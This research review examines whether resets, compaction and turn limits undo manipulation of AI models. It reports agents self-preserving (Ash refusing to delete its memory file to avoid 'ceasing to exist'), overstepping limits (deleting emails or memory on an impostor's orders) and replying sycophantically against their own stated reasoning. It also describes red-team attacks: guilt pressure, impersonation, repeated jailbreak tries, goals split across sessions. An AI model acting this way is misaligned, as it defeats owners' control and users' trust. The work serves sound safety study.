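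Some of the shifts probably made models more cautious, so a change isn't always for the worse. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the doubtful requests, and Geng and colleagues think this helped it convince the other model that a request might be harmful.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed 25% of its stated beliefs in debates but 40% of its actions, while GPT-5 changed more of its beliefs than of its actions. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore a poor way to check whether persuasion has affected what it will do.

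Stated beliefs and behaviour also changed at different times. When the team varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated beliefs shifted early and then settled, but behaviour kept changing as the rounds continued. If other models follow the same pattern, a reset after a few rounds would come too late to keep the model's stated views from changing in that conversation, but it could still prevent much of the change in behaviour. Someone who monitored only the model's opinions might also conclude that the persuasion had stopped working while the model's actions were still shifting.

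Models also changed their answers without anyone arguing with them. Geng and colleagues had six models read works by or about political and historical figures and then answer survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The share of changed answers ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. The changes were mostly smaller when the models did their own web research, perhaps because the research software kept short excerpts rather than whole works.

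The team then varied the amount of reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. More reading generally led to larger shifts with two conservative works, while with two progressive works the shifts came early or not at all. The models' first answers leaned progressive, so there were more answers for the conservative works to change.

A model may not need to read so much to change its answers. For a smaller set of works and questions, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83 to 90% of cases after reading the trimmed conservative works, compared with 90% after reading the full text. They conclude that a work's overall framing matters more than its specific information. But when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed 77% of its answers, and with the top 50 it changed 90%. A manipulator could fit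 that much text into one message, so a reset would do little to stop them.

### Pressure on newer models

Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to agree with its user. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested for it in conversations of up to 25 turns. Another model played a mistaken user who responded to each reply with a new argument. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other half assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often the tested model had asserted the false claim or stereotype as its own view by a given turn.

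| Model | False claims, 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include the 2 to 8% of questions on which the model's first reply did not take the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, so its own results may be biased, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

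Tang and colleagues stress that the rates rise with the length of the conversation. This is almost inevitable, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave in, and every further turn gave the user another attempt. The rate at which a model gave in on the false claims it was still resisting is more informative. For Claude Sonnet 5, this rate fell from 34% between turns 6 and 10 to 21% in the next five turns, and to about 7% in each of the last two sets of five.

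We would expect the opposite if pressure steadily accumulated, though the model was presumably firmest on the last questions left. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fit accumulation better. It gave in on about half of the false claims in the first five turns and on 86% of the rest in the next five.

The user's choice of arguments mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of false claims within five turns when the objections followed a fixed script, but on 50% when the user adapted them to its replies. Across the models, the position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of logical fallacies and 22% of plain objections. But the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

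In many of these conversations, the model may have given in without changing its view. Three of the commercial models sometimes show the reasoning they write before a reply. When they gave in on a false claim, this reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 83% of the cases examined, and in 65 to 87% for stereotypes. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct the claim, but the reply left the correction out. A manipulator may not care whether the model's view has changed if the model then acts on what it conceded, but SPINE tested only replies, not actions.

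*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more ordinary conversations of five turns, in which a simulated user might ask for feedback on some work and then push for praise. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed sycophancy in 26 to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. A high share is expected, because four of the five replies come after the first, and a model can't give in to pressure before the user has applied any.

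A standing instruction to put accuracy first lowered GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The whole conversation was still in the context, so a developer can make a model much firmer without a reset. The instruction also made the models colder. In separate conversations testing how they treated the user's feelings, circumstances and choices, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A second instruction that also asked for warmth avoided this problem and still lowered GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate to 8.2%. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

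### Guilt as a lever

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to Discord, a chat platform. Its persistent memory consisted of files that it could edit and that the software put into its context on every turn. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The team looked for possible failures and did not measure how often they would happen.

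One of the agents, Ash, had publicly posted a document that named six researchers without their consent. Alex, one of the six, complained. Ash apologised and offered to redact the name or remove the list, which would have been a proportionate remedy. Alex dismissed the offer and demanded more. Ash showed Alex the document, deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files, and eventually agreed to leave the server. It also said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but answered again whenever someone new wrote to it.

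A second researcher then noticed that Ash could still identify Alex. Ash had removed the names from its saved files, but the conversation was still in its context, so its assurance that the record was gone was misleading. Alex treated this as further proof of dishonesty and used it to press Ash for more.

This escalation differs from the foot-in-the-door technique, which begins with a harmless favour. Alex began with a real mistake the agent had made and treated every attempt to make up for it as inadequate, and the agent could not tell when it had done enough. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made the escalation possible.

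Ash did refuse one of Alex's demands, which was to delete its main memory file entirely. It first offered to do so, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate. When Alex made the deletion a condition of forgiveness, Ash declined, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". It still refused when another agent argued that wiping the memory would not destroy its identity.

The episode ended when Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash had spent over an hour committing to leave, but it immediately agreed to stay. The earlier conversation was presumably still in its context, so the pressure had produced a commitment too weak to survive one message from someone with authority. The team observed that its agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. A reset might also have ended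 the episode, but it would not have restored the notes Ash had already deleted.

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, resisted a different manipulation. A researcher emailed them from a personal address, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents identified this as social engineering (deceiving someone into granting access or giving up information) and refused. They also rejected the researcher's other proofs of identity.

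Their reasoning was weaker than the result suggests. They checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. A real owner who had lost access to their accounts couldn't have convinced them either.

We can't conclude from the two cases that agents resist deception better than guilt. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Ash on Kimi K2.5. Alex also had a genuine grievance and kept up the pressure for much longer.

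Mira was easier to persuade in small steps. Another researcher had started an ordinary conversation about research with both agents, then asked them to list and move files. Doug refused to move the file, but Mira moved it. After Doug pointed out the pattern, Mira acknowledged growing comfortable with "just this small thing" and promised to refuse such requests in future. The team found no record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so a reset might have erased the lesson.

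### When is it reasonable for a model to change its mind?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the other person examines it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding.

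Whether the target notices can't be the whole difference. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that people usually notice when someone nags or guilt-trips them, and we still call it manipulation. Some philosophers therefore count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. Others see a guilt trip as a kind of trick, because it makes the target feel more guilt than the situation warrants. Either account fits Alex's demands, since Ash's mistake called for an apology and a correction, but not for leaving the server.

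Philosophers developed these accounts for people, and nobody knows whether a model feels anything like guilt. A test can avoid the question by recording what the user offered and how the model's answers changed. It needs to record both because manipulative methods don't always work. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

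Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much new evidence should change a model's confidence in an answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 95% sure of the first, which is odds of 19 to 1. If a source that has been right 90% of the time then supports the second answer, the odds in favour of the second are multiplied by 9. The first is still favoured by 19 to 9, a probability of 68%, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. If the source had been right 99% of the time, the second answer would be favoured by 99 to 19, and the model should switch.

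The calculation assumes that the source's errors are independent of the model's. A user who keeps repeating "I'm sure" adds no new evidence after the first time, so the odds should stay the same however long the conversation lasts.

A test could therefore vary the evidence for the same claim, then vary the pressure while keeping the evidence the same. A reasonable model would respond only to the evidence. Geng and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. GPT-5 changed 73% of its stated beliefs when the persuader presented facts and 64% when the persuader cited high-status supporters, who should usually count for much less on a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished between the two better, changing 27% of its stated beliefs in response to facts and 15% in response to high-status supporters.

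In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, factual questions together with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt described the claim's source as more accurate. When the user and a credible source disagreed, the models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. But the models followed unsupported claims more often when they came from the user than from a neutral third party.

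Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer, rather than the user, made little difference. This suggests that a wish to please the user does not explain the whole effect. SPINE suggests that models do try to please the user, because they gave in while their reasoning still supported the correct position. Both explanations may be right, because a single mistaken claim and two dozen rounds of pressure could affect a model differently.

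In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small open models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers 71% of the time and corrected wrong ones 61% of the time. On one fact-checking dataset, training it to resist pressure reduced unsupported changes by 33 percentage points, but also reduced justified corrections by 49 to 54 points. Training it both to resist pressure and to correct its errors worked better, but the trade-off remained in some tests.

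Ma and colleagues score a change in a model's answer by whether it moves towards or away from the correct one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that a test should judge the change by the evidence available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can be true. Their standard is better for detecting manipulation, because a model that gives in to nagging is unsafe even if the user happens to be right.

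A test that measures only resistance to persuasion would favor stubborn models. In the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may have had better grounds for its own answers, like the model that was 95% sure, but that can't explain why instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made the same model less responsive to credible sources. FIGS has a rule against ignoring new evidence, but none of the eight models it tested broke it, so its conversations may have been too easy to reveal this problem.

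A reset removes good evidence along with pressure. If a user has corrected a model's mistake with a reliable source, the model may repeat the mistake in the next conversation.

Manipulators can also forge evidence. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal spent three weeks with another shop run by Claude, this one supervised by an AI chief executive. According to their account, republished by To Vima, they staged a "boardroom coup" against that supervisor. One reporter forged a company document and the minutes of a board meeting. An instruction to resist pressure would not have helped much, because the documents looked like a reason to change course. A test for manipulation should therefore include false evidence that a careful model could detect, such as an unverifiable document from someone who stands to gain.

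## Which kinds of reset undo the influence?

Opening a new conversation should restore a model's original behaviour after a user has talked it into a wrong answer, but other operations that people call resets may not. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Adi Shnaidman compared eight ways of repairing a conversation after such pressure. Removing or replacing the history usually worked, but telling the model to disregard it rarely did.

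### What the pressure leaves behind

Shnaidman used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many fields. A scripted user suggested a particular wrong answer, then argued for it with more confidence, and finally insisted on it, with the model answering each time. After a repair, the model got the same question again. The test covered seven small open models from 2023 and 2024, giving 14 model-dataset pairs.

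Shnaidman calls the remaining effect sycophancy hysteresis. Hysteresis is a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause, as when a nail stays magnetic after someone takes the magnet away. If w is the wrong answer and r(c) is the context after the repair, the measure is

p(w | x, r(c)) − p(w | x, ∅).

Models can assign a wrong answer some probability before anyone argues for it, so the probability with no history is subtracted from the probability after the reset. On average, the models gave the wrong answer a probability of 10% with no history and 40% after the pressure and a verbal reset, a gap of 30 percentage points. Neutral conversations of the same length left no gap, so length was not the cause.

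| Repair | What happens to the history | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | Stays | 2 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | Stays | 2 |
| A system instruction says to ignore unsupported claims | Stays | 2 |
| The model has to verify its answer first | Stays | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Summary replaces it | 11 |
| Restatement of the question and the verified facts | Restatement replaces it | 12 |
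| Cutting every turn with pressure in it | Goes | 14 |
| Starting afresh | Goes | 14 |

These counts depend on a strict standard. To count as restored, a pair had to come within 0.025 of the original probability of the wrong answer and nearly match the original accuracy and confidence. Only two pairs passed after the ordinary verbal reset, both on TruthfulQA. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B missed narrowly, with a gap of 0.037, and Llama 3.1 8B missed because it overcorrected, becoming less likely to choose the wrong answer than it was originally. On MMLU-Pro, every model kept a gap of at least 0.18, so a looser standard would not have changed the result there.

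Starting afresh was almost certain to work, because it recreates the conversation used for comparison. The neutral summary was a more informative test, but Shnaidman wrote it in advance, leaving out which answer the user had favoured and adding that no user claim counted as verified. Because the summary contained no pressure, its few failures probably came from small effects of the new wording. A model that summarises its own conversation might not write such a neutral summary.

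### Why an instruction to disregard the history fails

A verbal reset leaves the old turns in the context, so its effect depends on how well the model has been trained to discount them. On MMLU-Pro, the pressure raised Mistral 7B's average probability for the wrong answer from 9% to 92%, and the verbal reset lowered it to 75%. In log-odds, the pressure added about 4.7 and the reset removed only 1.3. On TruthfulQA, the same reset removed nearly all of the effect on Qwen2.5 7B, whose average probability for the wrong answer rose from 10% to 93% under pressure and fell to 11% after the reset.

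The model's own replies may be part of the problem. When a user retracts a claim, the model's earlier answers agreeing with it remain in the conversation, and Shnaidman's experiment can't separate the influence of those answers from that of the claim. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in a test where a newer Claude model continues real conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles that older models had sometimes handled badly. The newer model treats the old replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

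Removing only part of the pressure didn't restore the models either. In five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman deleted the pressure turns one by one, starting with the most insistent. The average gap fell from 0.46 to 0.41 after the first deletion and to 0.28 after the second, and disappeared only after the third. When only the tentative first suggestion and the model's reply to it were left, 60% of the effect remained. Software that cuts old turns to save space therefore can't be relied on to remove an influence unless it cuts all the turns that carry it.

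Adding trusted evidence to the verbal reset also worked, even with the entire history in place. In Shnaidman's test, it raised accuracy across the 14 pairs from 37% to 93% and reduced the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer from 41% to 4%. But the evidence came from the benchmark's answer key. A real assistant would have to find reliable evidence itself, and a manipulator might be supplying false evidence at the same time.

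Larger and newer models may follow verbal resets better. The agent Ash, for example, dropped its promise to leave the server after one message from its owner, presumably with the whole dispute still in its context. Shnaidman also tested only factual questions with fixed answers, and some exploratory runs with open-ended answers showed weaker effects that varied more between models. The exact counts may therefore not hold for current assistants.

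### Compaction as a partial reset

Compaction removes the history, as the neutral summary did, but the model that took part in the conversation usually writes the replacement text, and the wording of that text affects how much influence remains. In another of Shnaidman's tests, the history mentioned the wrong answer but nobody argued for it. A neutral mention raised the answer's probability by 0.165, even after a verbal reset. When the history quoted the answer as a user's claim and added that it was not evidence, the rise was only 0.046. A summary that records who said something and whether anyone checked it should therefore carry over less influence than one that states it as background.

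A summary also loses information, including rules that were meant to keep the model safe. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction shortens the context by 90 to 99%, and that the information it keeps can vary between runs.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, described asking an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her account in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She repeatedly told it to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*.

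*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this incident into an experiment with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary left out the user's instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without permission in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the total from 30 sessions to 13.

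Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern across seven models. No model broke a rule while the rule was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. The quality of the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. In trials with company policies, DeepSeek V4 Flash broke the rule 93% of the time after its own summary, but 13% of the time after a summary by GLM-5.1.

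Compaction mostly affected rules that existed only in the context. Violations of company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, rose by 6 points, because the models' training already discouraged such violations. An owner who relies on custom restrictions has more reason to worry about compaction than one who relies on the model's trained refusals.

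These experiments forced compaction under fairly harsh conditions, often with small or mid-sized models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on long programming tasks that came with three rules against cheating. Although the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints, an average of 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.9 from the tenth. Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The models differed widely, from 0.5 rules missing per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

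Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. Wang and colleagues had found that summaries kept only 17% on average, but they had inserted their rules into long conversations about other matters, where a rule is easier to overlook. In the real sessions, the summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

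Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. After manipulation, such a summary would tend to keep the manipulator's goal, which has become the current task, and drop the rule against it, which is only a side condition. However, these experiments measured whether rules were lost, not whether manipulation survived, so they don't show how often this happens.

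A simple remedy is to keep the rules outside the summary. Chen's software copied them back in word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and ordinary violations fell to zero on all seven models. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect standing instructions from the user's messages, and this kept over 90% of them. If the user is the manipulator, however, this second method would also preserve an instruction such as "treat me as an administrator from now on". To prevent this, the software would have to record who gave each rule and whether that person had the authority to give it.

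### Turn limits on Bing Chat

The best-known use of forced resets came from Microsoft, which added a chat model to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In one of the early conversations that went badly, which Fortune (2023) relayed from the Washington Post, the bot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when it learned that the user was a journalist. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, an update after the first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or respond to provocation in ways that didn't fit its intended tone.

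Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Both explanations place the problem in the accumulated context, so clearing it was an obvious remedy. Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with the context cleared at the end of every session. The company expected little inconvenience, since most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

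Many users wanted the longer conversations back. Within days, Microsoft said the original trouble had occurred in a handful of cases and raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day. It also added a counter, because people couldn't tell when they would have to start over. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* describes a later increase as part of an almost weekly series. By June the limits were 30 turns per session and 300 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

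Microsoft's limits were a reasonable response to a model that drifted in long chats, but they would have done much less against deliberate escalation. Most of Crescendo's shortest successful attacks took three turns or fewer, short enough to fit within even the first limit. The daily allowance also allowed at least ten full-length sessions at every stage. Microsoft did not publish failure rates from before and after the change, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from the limits and how much from changes to the model.

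### Conversations that the model ends

Instead of applying the same fixed limit to every user, a developer can let the model end a conversation that has gone wrong. Anthropic announced this ability for its consumer chat applications in August 2025 (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude may end a conversation only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a persistently abusive or harmful conversation. Anthropic directs it not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The company developed the feature mainly in case models have welfare that deserves protection, though it also sees some relevance to safeguards.

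When Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it but can immediately open another. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose important long-running conversations. The new branch keeps the history before the edited message, so it is a complete reset only if the user edits the first one. A manipulator who goes back one or two messages keeps most of the build-up and removes Claude's objection.

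Anthropic has since expanded its use of the feature. From 12 November 2026, its usage policy prohibits sustained and needless abuse of its models. Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the company will enforce this rule mainly by ending conversations, and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) adds that the feature also covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Someone who builds trust patiently and politely would not meet these conditions, so the feature mostly affects other users.

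### The cost to honest users

Every reset that removes a manipulator's progress also removes an honest user's. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, users had given an average of about six instructions before compaction. After a complete reset, they would have to remember and repeat all of them, along with any corrections they had made. If sessions were limited to five turns, a 30-turn task would take six sessions, and the user would have to do this five times.

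A reset does less harm when the work exists outside the conversation. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at different points during long tasks whose files stayed on disk, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell on one of the three benchmarks, from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the most frequent compaction. A programmer can usually point a new session to the code, but someone who has spent an hour explaining a medical problem or a family conflict has nothing comparable unless they save the conversation.

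A less drastic option is to leave the history in place and run a safety check on each request twice, once with the history and once without. This extends the pretext stripping that Kumarappan and Mujoo proposed, which uses only the check without history. If the model answers only when both checks approve, an attack's success rate can't exceed the lower of its rates against each check alone. If the checks judged requests as GPT-4o did in their experiment, the success rate for illegal activities would fall from 59.4% to at most 27.4%. For offensive content, the history had made the model more cautious, so the limit would be 66.0%, compared with 73.8% using only the check without history.

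The double check still misses attacks like Crescendo, whose last message may look harmless without the text it refers to. The check without history then passes the message, and the check with history may be misled by the same conversation as the model. The double check also refuses honest requests more often than a single check. If each check wrongly refused 2% of them, the two together could refuse up to 4%, and the extra refusals would affect people whose earlier messages had given a good reason for asking. Many ordinary messages, such as "now do the same for the second one", can't be understood without the history.

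For these reasons, the system would do better to treat a disagreement between the checks as a warning sign than to refuse automatically. It could then ask the user to confirm an action, or pass the conversation to a stricter reviewer. This would limit the inconvenience to cases where the history changes the verdict, though the reviewer would still have to work out whether the user had given the model a good reason or just kept pressing.

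## How can resets help the manipulator?

A reset removes the model's earlier refusals along with the manipulator's influence, and only the manipulator remembers what happened. The model therefore won't be on guard the next time, unlike a person who has already caught a fraudster once.

### An impostor in a new channel

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues recorded a case of this with Ash, the agent that a researcher had pressured with guilt in the same two-week experiment. Someone who was not Ash's owner kept asking it for sensitive information about other users. Ash flagged the requests as suspicious, refused to deal with that person again, and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The person then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected the deception because a Discord account keeps its user ID when the display name changes,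 and it refused again.

The impostor next opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. There Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person. It concluded that it was talking to its owner based only on the name and tone. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people. The impostor also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

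The impostor's user ID, which had exposed the impostor in the first channel, was the same in the second. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions. They add that this works only on platforms with a stable ID, and that an agent which deals with people across many services may not have one.

This is a single case, and nobody tested whether the private channel would have worked without the earlier attempts. It probably would have, since Ash didn't know about those attempts there. Ash may have been no more gullible in the new channel than it was before the impostor first approached it, but two failed attempts should have made it more suspicious, and the new channel removed that effect.

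A reset also helps manipulators who don't lie about their identity, because it removes earlier refusals from the history. The edited role-play conversations showed that a refusal left in the history makes later compliance less likely.

### Trying again

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to a manipulator who keeps opening new conversations, each with a chance p of success. In the toy model where influence adds up, a reset every five turns held p at 7.6%. The table shows how the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, for that value of p and two lower ones.

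| Chance per conversation | 10 tries | 30 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 55% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Bing Chat's first limits allowed ten conversations of five turns each per day. To keep the chance that at least one of 30 tries succeeds below 10%, a developer would have to reduce the chance per conversation to about 0.35%.

Whether short conversations are still an improvement depends on how influence builds up. Suppose a manipulator has 50 turns. If influence accumulates without fading, one long conversation is almost certain to succeed by the end, while ten short ones have a 55% chance in total, so resets protect the model. If only 80% of the influence survives each turn, a single request at the end of one long conversation has a 7.6% chance. A request at the end of each of ten short ones has a 3.5% chance, which gives a 30%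 chance that at least one succeeds. The manipulator could also ask ten times within the long conversation, but each refusal would then stay in the context.

Forced resets neither create nor remove the opportunity to try again, because anyone can open a new conversation at any time. A success rate per conversation is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know how many conversations one manipulator can have.

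Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the formula's estimate is too high when some requests never succeed, as in the earlier comparison with GPT-4o, and too low when the manipulator learns from failure. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated attackers who could see only whether a monitor allowed or blocked each request. Attackers who used this information to choose their next approach had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one approach.

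Measured results can be quite close to the formula. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated attacker up to ten independent single-message attempts at each of 120 harmful requests. Against Llama 3.1 8B with the paper's defence added, the attacker succeeded on 11.7% of the requests within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. The first figure implies a chance of about 4% per attempt, so the formula predicts 34% within ten. Against the undefended model, the attacker succeeded on 67.5% within three attempts and 90.8% within ten. The formula predicts 98% within ten, and the result was lower presumably because some requests were harder than others.

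### When failure has a price

The arithmetic changes if a failed attempt can cost the manipulator their account. Suppose the company suspends the account after a failed try with probability s, and the manipulator otherwise keeps going. Each try then ends the matter in success with probability p or in suspension with probability (1 − p)s. The chance that it eventually ends in success is

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

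With p at 7.6% and no suspensions, a manipulator who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If one failure in ten leads to a suspension, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 45%, and if half of them do, it falls to 14%. Suspensions achieve this large improvement without making the model any harder to persuade.

The improvement lasts only as long as accounts are hard to replace. With five accounts and a 14% chance of success on each, a manipulator succeeds at least once about 53% of the time. Suspensions also require someone to notice and record the failures, which a model with an empty context can't do.

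### A goal divided among sessions

A model that starts afresh each day can't connect the questions a manipulator asks on different days. Suppose a man asks a neighbour on Monday when the family across the road goes on holiday, on Wednesday whether they have a dog, and on Friday how loud their alarm is. By Friday the neighbour should be worried. Three different neighbours, each asked one of the questions, would have no more reason to worry than the model does.

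Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three scopes of observation by how much a safety monitor can read at once. They describe attacks that split a harmful goal across isolated sessions. Each session contains only an innocent-looking part, and the attacker combines the results elsewhere.

| Scope | What the monitor reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | The latest message and reply | Gradual escalation |
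| Session | One whole conversation | Repeated tries and divided goals |
| Cross-session | Several conversations, linked together | Work spread over accounts that nobody has linked |

If each part of the task is ordinary enough, even a reader with perfect judgement who sees only one session would have to let it through, because honest people ask for the same things. The manipulator doesn't need to build trust or influence the model, as they would in a long con, because the method relies only on the model not remembering earlier sessions.

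Li, Wulianghai and colleagues reached this conclusion by analysing published attacks. They ran no experiments on divided goals because they found no implementations suited to controlled tests. Isak and Dressman (2026) ran such an experiment in *Magnet*. Specialists broke two harmful projects, one in phishing and one in weapons, into smaller tasks. Nine models received the tasks all together in one message, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new session. In the new sessions, a task could include a finished product from an earlier task, but none of the earlier conversation. A run counted as a success if it produced at least half the items on a checklist for the project.

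The average success rate was 18.7% with one message, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the sessions were separate. The rise from 26% to 37.4% is the best available estimate of how much a reset can help this kind of attacker. However, a simulated user worked on each separate task until it was complete, which may have allowed more exchanges.

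The averages hide large differences between models. Dividing the work made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on almost every item of both checklists, however the tasks were presented. The experiment shows that a divided goal can get past some models, but two projects and 20 runs per combination are too few to rank them.

### Letting the protective side remember

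One response is to have a separate monitor keep a record of earlier conversations, outside the model's context. Starting a new conversation would then remove the manipulator's influence over the model without erasing the evidence of manipulation. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) made an early case for this, with tests in which the defender monitors a user's whole stream of requests.

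Isak and Dressman's own monitor, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of attack components for each user. After every session, a language model checks the assistant's replies for components on a prepared list, and any it finds stay in the inventory. The system flags the user when the inventory holds enough of the components for one kind of attack. Harmless conversations don't change the inventory, so an attacker can't dilute it with small talk.

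Isak and Dressman used 336 scenarios to compare Magnet with a detector that judged each session separately. That detector was correct for 96% of the users it flagged, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. Magnet caught 75.0%, with nearly the same precision. However, Magnet can only recognise attacks whose components experts have listed in advance, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses only one account.

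#### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

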